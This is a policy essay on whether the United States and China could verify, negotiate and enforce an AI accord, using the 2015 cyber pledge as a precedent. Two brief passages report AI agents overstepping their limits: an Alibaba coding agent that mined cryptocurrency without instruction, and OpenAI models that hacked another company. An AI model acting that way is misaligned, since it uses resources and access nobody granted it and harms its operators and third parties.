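Checks on an AI accord would naturally begin with chips. Training an advanced model requires data, algorithms and computing hardware, and Harack and colleagues point out that hardware is the easiest of the three to control because it is physical. Each government could declare how many advanced chips its country had and where they were. The other government would compare the declaration with factory output, sales records and electricity use, then ask to see a sample of the chips.

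Washington already has part of this information, since American companies need licences to sell advanced chips to China. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, while it tried to develop its own. American sales records don't include the chips China makes itself, so they will become less useful as Chinese production grows. For a complete count, Washington would need output figures from Chinese factories and a right to check them, and it asked for nothing comparable in 2015. Beijing would surely ask for the same figures and the same right from American companies, including for chips in data centres that do military work.

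Arms control offers plenty of experience with declarations and inspections. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Inspectors could use some of the same methods in a data centre, such as counting the machines, comparing serial numbers and looking for equipment missing from the declaration. But a chip looks the same whatever it is computing, so inspectors could work out a site's capacity from a count but not how it had been used.

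Inspectors would also enter the buildings where companies keep their most valuable models. A Chinese engineer checking a limit on training at an American data centre might learn enough about its security to help hackers steal the weights later, and an American engineer in China might do the same. Checking the limit on training could therefore make it easier to break a promise not to steal models. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a tradeoff between transparency and security and see it as the central political obstacle to some of these agreements.

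### Checking the computation itself

To get round that tradeoff, Harack and colleagues propose machines that would check the computing while revealing as little as possible about it. In one scheme, each country would install special-purpose verification hardware in its data centres, and the two governments would set up a shared data centre, using machines and software that both governments had inspected. The hardware would supply evidence of what the chips had been doing, and the shared centre would test that evidence against the agreed rules. Each side would learn whether the other had kept to the limit, but would not see the other's models or customer data.

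Harack and colleagues think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They are encouraged by the internet, which already depends on cryptography to verify things between computers all over the world. The comparison is fair up to a point, but while cryptography can show that a record came from a particular machine and wasn't altered afterwards, it can't show that a government has no other machines. A country could run one data centre honestly under foreign supervision and train a forbidden model in a building it never declared. The scheme would therefore depend on an accurate count of the chips, and on intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites.

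**On-chip measures** would build the checks into the processors, so that a chip recorded its own work or blocked certain kinds. They would be harder for a cheat to disconnect than a separate device. Measures that needed newly designed chips would take longer to introduce, because chips already in use would lack them. Each country would also have to trust the manufacturer. China has good reason not to, after the NSA broke into Huawei, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Huawei chip's report on what a Chinese data centre was doing. Separate devices that both governments had taken apart and examined would probably be easier to agree on.

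All these arrangements would need continuing permission, which the 2015 method did not. A government that wanted to cheat could expel the inspectors or switch off the devices, but the other side would notice immediately. By contrast, either government could abandon the 2015 pledge without telling anyone.

### People who talk

Whistleblowers could help verify an accord without new technology. An engineer who worked on a secret training run could report it to a foreign government or a newspaper, and might also know what the model was for. Harack and colleagues list access to personnel as a possible element of verification. An accord could let inspectors interview staff in private and forbid employers from punishing them for what they say.

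For now, this source would mostly help Beijing. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 in protest at what he considered reckless safety risks. American companies have also published embarrassing details about their own models' behaviour. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a far greater personal risk. Washington had better evidence than Beijing about the 2015 pledge, but it might have less about limits on training, and it would have to persuade Beijing to let foreign officials question Chinese engineers without a minder present.

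## What would bring both governments into an AI accord and keep them there?

The pressure that got China to sign the 2015 pledge would be hard to repeat for AI. Washington has already imposed many of the penalties it could otherwise threaten, and China has better ways to retaliate than it had then. The most ambitious idea under discussion, a deliberate slowdown of AI development, would require each country to give up far more than the pledge did. Smaller commitments have a better chance, particularly those that each government would want to keep for its own reasons.

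People who write about AI accords seldom mention the 2015 pledge and tend to draw on Cold War precedents instead. One exception is *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a piece for the think tank CEPA on what to expect from the September 2026 summit. In it, Elly Rostoum cited the pledge as a warning, saying that if it ever had any teeth, they were "pretty much gone". She remembered it as a deal to stop hacking each other. That is much broader than what the presidents agreed, and by that standard the pledge failed on the first day.

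### Which conditions of 2015 still hold?

| Condition | September 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty in reserve | Sanctions on about five companies, ready but unused | Chip controls already in force; some further penalties threatened and held back |
| A summit deadline | One state visit that Xi wanted to protect | Three summits since May, with few demands attached |
| A request that cost China little | Stop one kind of hacking | Cheap for an incident channel, expensive for a slowdown |
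| A face-saving text | Matching promises about future conduct, with no admission | Possible, but Trump now needs one too |
| A domestic reason for Xi | Getting army officers out of business | Keeping AI from threatening the party's rule |

Two former American officials who took part in the 2015 talks told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that China gave way because it feared sanctions that would taint Xi's visit. This is an American account of Chinese motives, but it comes from people who watched the Chinese side negotiate.

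In 2015 Washington could offer to hold back a penalty, but with chip controls already in force, it mostly has to offer to lift one, and it has been trading that relief for other things. By May 2026 it had cleared ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips. According to TNW, sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, an American laboratory must verify each shipment, buyers must certify that they will not put the chips to military use, and the deal includes a 25 percent revenue share. None of those terms concerns how China develops AI. An article in Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". The relief may also not be worth much to Beijing. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that Washington got little in return for allowing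 new sales of chips that China did not want.

Washington still has some penalties in reserve, including the June plan to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American controls as caught between deal-making and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path the most likely. A middle path may be worse for bargaining than either, because Beijing could not tell what would trigger a penalty or what would end it. Washington also wants concessions from China now. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, in 2025 it was asking for minerals, magnets and an end to a boycott of American soybeans, while its 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage.

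Xi's state visit in September 2026, in almost the same week of the year as in 2015, again set a deadline, but Washington had no demand. Obama had spent weeks before the 2015 visit saying what he wanted. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. After meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as Prescott recounts. By contrast, Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that in China's account, Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. This time the American president was the reluctant one, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which has Xi urging safeguards while Trump resists curbs.

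Prescott fears that people will remember the summit as "a fatal blunder". The Americans asked for a way to report incidents and, as far as the public record shows, little else, so it is impossible to know what more China would have agreed to. Kevin Allison, a CEPA fellow, had predicted at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, which is roughly what the summit produced. His forecast doesn't settle whether Prescott is right, because modest American requests would have led to the same result as Chinese refusal.

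Some requests that seem narrow to Washington would require major concessions from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, and they would have to stop doing so for the most capable ones if Bessent's aim were taken literally. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, warn that China would see pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry.

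A better candidate may be a rule against letting AI improve itself without people involved. Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, wants Washington to bar American labs from fully automating their research. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has told state media something very similar, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Neither government has adopted the idea, and each would struggle to check whether the other was following it. But the rule is specific, and neither side would have to admit wrongdoing to accept it.

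Sam Altman of OpenAI said a deal between the two presidents would be "like a one-page document". It could be that short, since the cyber agreement took four bullet points, but the difficulty is finding words that both leaders can defend at home. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions: Washington must distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and it must first show that any rules bind its own companies, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the second condition as mostly met, because the government restricted several American models in 2026 and an Illinois law will require audits. That seems generous, since the audits begin only in 2028 and the administration has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. Trump, for his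 part, would need a text that he could present as something other than regulation.

Xi has a domestic reason to worry about AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue system causing chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule, which is the party's highest priority. China has already had some scares. Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and in March 2026 the government banned state workers from using a popular agent. Allison draws the opposite conclusion from the same motive, that a government preoccupied with protecting the party means something different by "risk".

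Both can be right, but fear of AI supports an accord less directly than Xi's motive did in 2015, when he wanted to discipline his own officers and the pledge covered their conduct. Chinese officials now see America as the main source of AI danger. Fear of AI therefore gives Xi a reason to regulate Chinese labs on his own and to want American labs restrained, but not an obvious reason to accept an accord that limits Chinese labs.

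The AI talks also lack an envoy like Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who settled most of the 2015 deal in four days. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, and American veterans of earlier talks complain that it is hard to find anyone authorised to negotiate. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, says China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject that changes so quickly. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the party might set up a leading group on AI, a type of committee that Xi often chairs. Such a group would at least give American negotiators a counterpart.

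### Threaten, trade or just talk?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses. The threat is meant to make second place under an agreement look better than falling further behind without one.

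The 2015 record partly supports this, because a threat did get China to negotiate. But that threat concerned only a handful of companies, and China could avoid it by promising to stop something it denied doing. A threat big enough to make China slow down its AI industry would have to put the whole economy at risk, and in September 2026 Beijing promised countermeasures over penalties on its AI labs alone.

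The threat would also confirm Beijing's existing suspicions. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with CCTV had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown while also advocating tighter limits on China's access to chip-making equipment and foreign data centres, and Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy. Salib's proposal would deliberately link a slowdown to such limits.

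In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall is more confident that Trump has the stronger bargaining position, but his opening anecdote suggests that this could make China less willing to agree. When he told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A weaker rival may see an agreement with the stronger one as a step towards its own defeat.

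American opponents of a slowdown fear that China would use the time to overtake the United States. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that they misread Beijing's capabilities. One estimate supports him, putting China's computing power at only a seventh of America's. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without being overtaken, even if China signed nothing. But China would then benefit from American restraint without committing to anything, and would have less reason to sign an accord.

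The Brookings paper proposes regular meetings instead of bargaining. Technical officials from both countries would compare how they test models and how they limit dangers such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and faulty advice that damages infrastructure. Neither government would make its actions conditional on the other's. The paper's example is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, since each had its own reasons for it.

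Others want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines, including one against stealing models. According to the Brookings paper, even Triolo's version is too ambitious at this stage.

The history of the 2015 pledge gives their caution some support. The parts that lasted were those that suited the government keeping them. The United States went on observing a rule it already had, and the PLA, whose business activities Xi wanted to end, seems largely to have stayed away from commercial hacking. The MSS had no comparable reason to stop. This is only one case, though, and it also shows the limits of the Brookings approach. If governments promise only what suits them, an accord will not affect the conduct that worries the other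 side most.

Few people in Washington support trading chips for safety promises. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), wants the United States to reject any such deal. He notes that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. But an adviser to the Chinese government says Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese labs have released several impressive models since April 2026. If so, technical talks will be easier to hold, but the United States will have less to offer China in them.

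Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted before the September summit that the two governments would get beyond a statement of principles, and added that progress "might also need some accident or crisis". He may be right, but it would have to be worse than that summer's incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. That incident led only to a phone line whose details are still unsettled.

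### A promise that binds Washington too

The comparison with 2015 is weakest on this question. In 2015, the United States accused China of hacking and won concessions without giving up anything itself. An agreement to slow AI development would require the United States to give up something significant.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* raises this concern and favours talking to Beijing but signing nothing. It cites two older treaties under which the honest parties lost ground. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built what it liked, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and secretly built a huge arsenal of them.

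China never withdrew from the 2015 pledge, but its hackers apparently carried on, repeating the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention on a much smaller scale. American companies were no worse protected than they would have been without the pledge, because the United States had given nothing up. An AI slowdown would be riskier because the United States would have to hold back its own development. R Street goes too far in claiming that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since inspectors could at least count chips.

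Bessent stated the American objection on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The burden of inspection would also fall unevenly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows down, and the two sides agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, because most of the chips are there. The actual American share of chips is not far from the one in this scenario. In a real negotiation, Beijing might well be the government demanding proof, and Washington the one refusing to admit foreign inspectors.

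Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor in May that he supported talks so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". But American politicians have hardly begun to discuss letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which is much harder to support than talks.

### What might keep an accord in force?

Washington and Beijing did not agree in 2015 on what would happen if either broke the agreement, and Washington never punished the companies that profited. Both facts are well documented, but we can only guess whether an agreed response would have prevented the later theft.

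*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes two kinds of enforcement in existing proposals for limiting AI. The first is sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. The second would give each country a key to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt the other's work by withholding the key it holds. The paper assumes that nobody will have built such keys in time.

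A slowdown would also allow a response to cheating that the 2015 pledge did not. American agencies could hardly answer Chinese theft by stealing for American companies without breaking their own rule, but a country that has slowed its AI work can speed up again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that restraint can last only if each country could act in time after the other secretly advanced. It applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A government that expected to discover cheating too late would have good reason to leave early, or never to join. The reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from a model with assumed payoffs, not from any accord governments have tried.

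An exit procedure would also help. Japan's departure from the naval treaty was at least visible, and R Street considers the hidden Soviet programme the worse failure. The 2015 pledge had no exit procedure and simply faded. Under most proposals to limit AI, the limits would eventually end, if only because permanent ones would give up the technology's benefits.

There is firmer evidence for keeping an accord separate from trade disputes. In December 2018 and December 2025, Washington reportedly dropped sanctions over Chinese hacking to protect a trade truce. There is less evidence that trade disputes made China cheat. Thorbecke, McGuire and the Brookings authors all want AI safety kept separate from tariffs or chip controls.

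Salib advises keeping AI separate from trade, but the two governments have combined them. Bessent leads for the United States on both, and in September he and vice premier He Lifeng included AI in a meeting about trade. R Street objects that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. The larger problem is that Bessent, who would have to propose punishing a breach, also has a trade truce to protect, as Steven Mnuchin did in 2018. Salib's advice may also be hard to follow, because economic pressure helped produce the 2015 pledge. Washington might have to link AI to trade to get a signature, and then convince Beijing that it had stopped linking them.

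Another common suggestion is a channel that outlasts the leaders who created it. The official cyber dialogue lapsed after 2017, and the official AI talks stopped for two years after a single meeting in Geneva. Unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, through three American administrations, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Such talks cannot commit anyone, and some American officials allege that China sends spies to them.

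Earlier contact between the two governments may make an AI accord easier to begin. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares American attempts to share the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact helped the sharing succeed with the Soviet Union, and the lack of it hindered attempts with China and Pakistan. This history is weaker evidence that contact helps governments keep their promises. The Boyusec case counts against that idea, because China gave no meaningful answer in 2017 even though the channel was open.

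The idea that benefits should continue only while a country complies is almost entirely inference. China got its whole reward, a smooth state visit without sanctions, at once in September 2015. An AI accord could spread the reward over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions giving China access to the previous generation of American models. Washington has shown with the H200 licences that it can already attach conditions to a sale and check each shipment, though using licences to reward compliance would be the chips-for-safety trade that Singer rejects. Sharing safety research is less controversial, but the Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish it openly. That is probably the right choice for safety, but neither government could then withhold the research from a partner that cheated.
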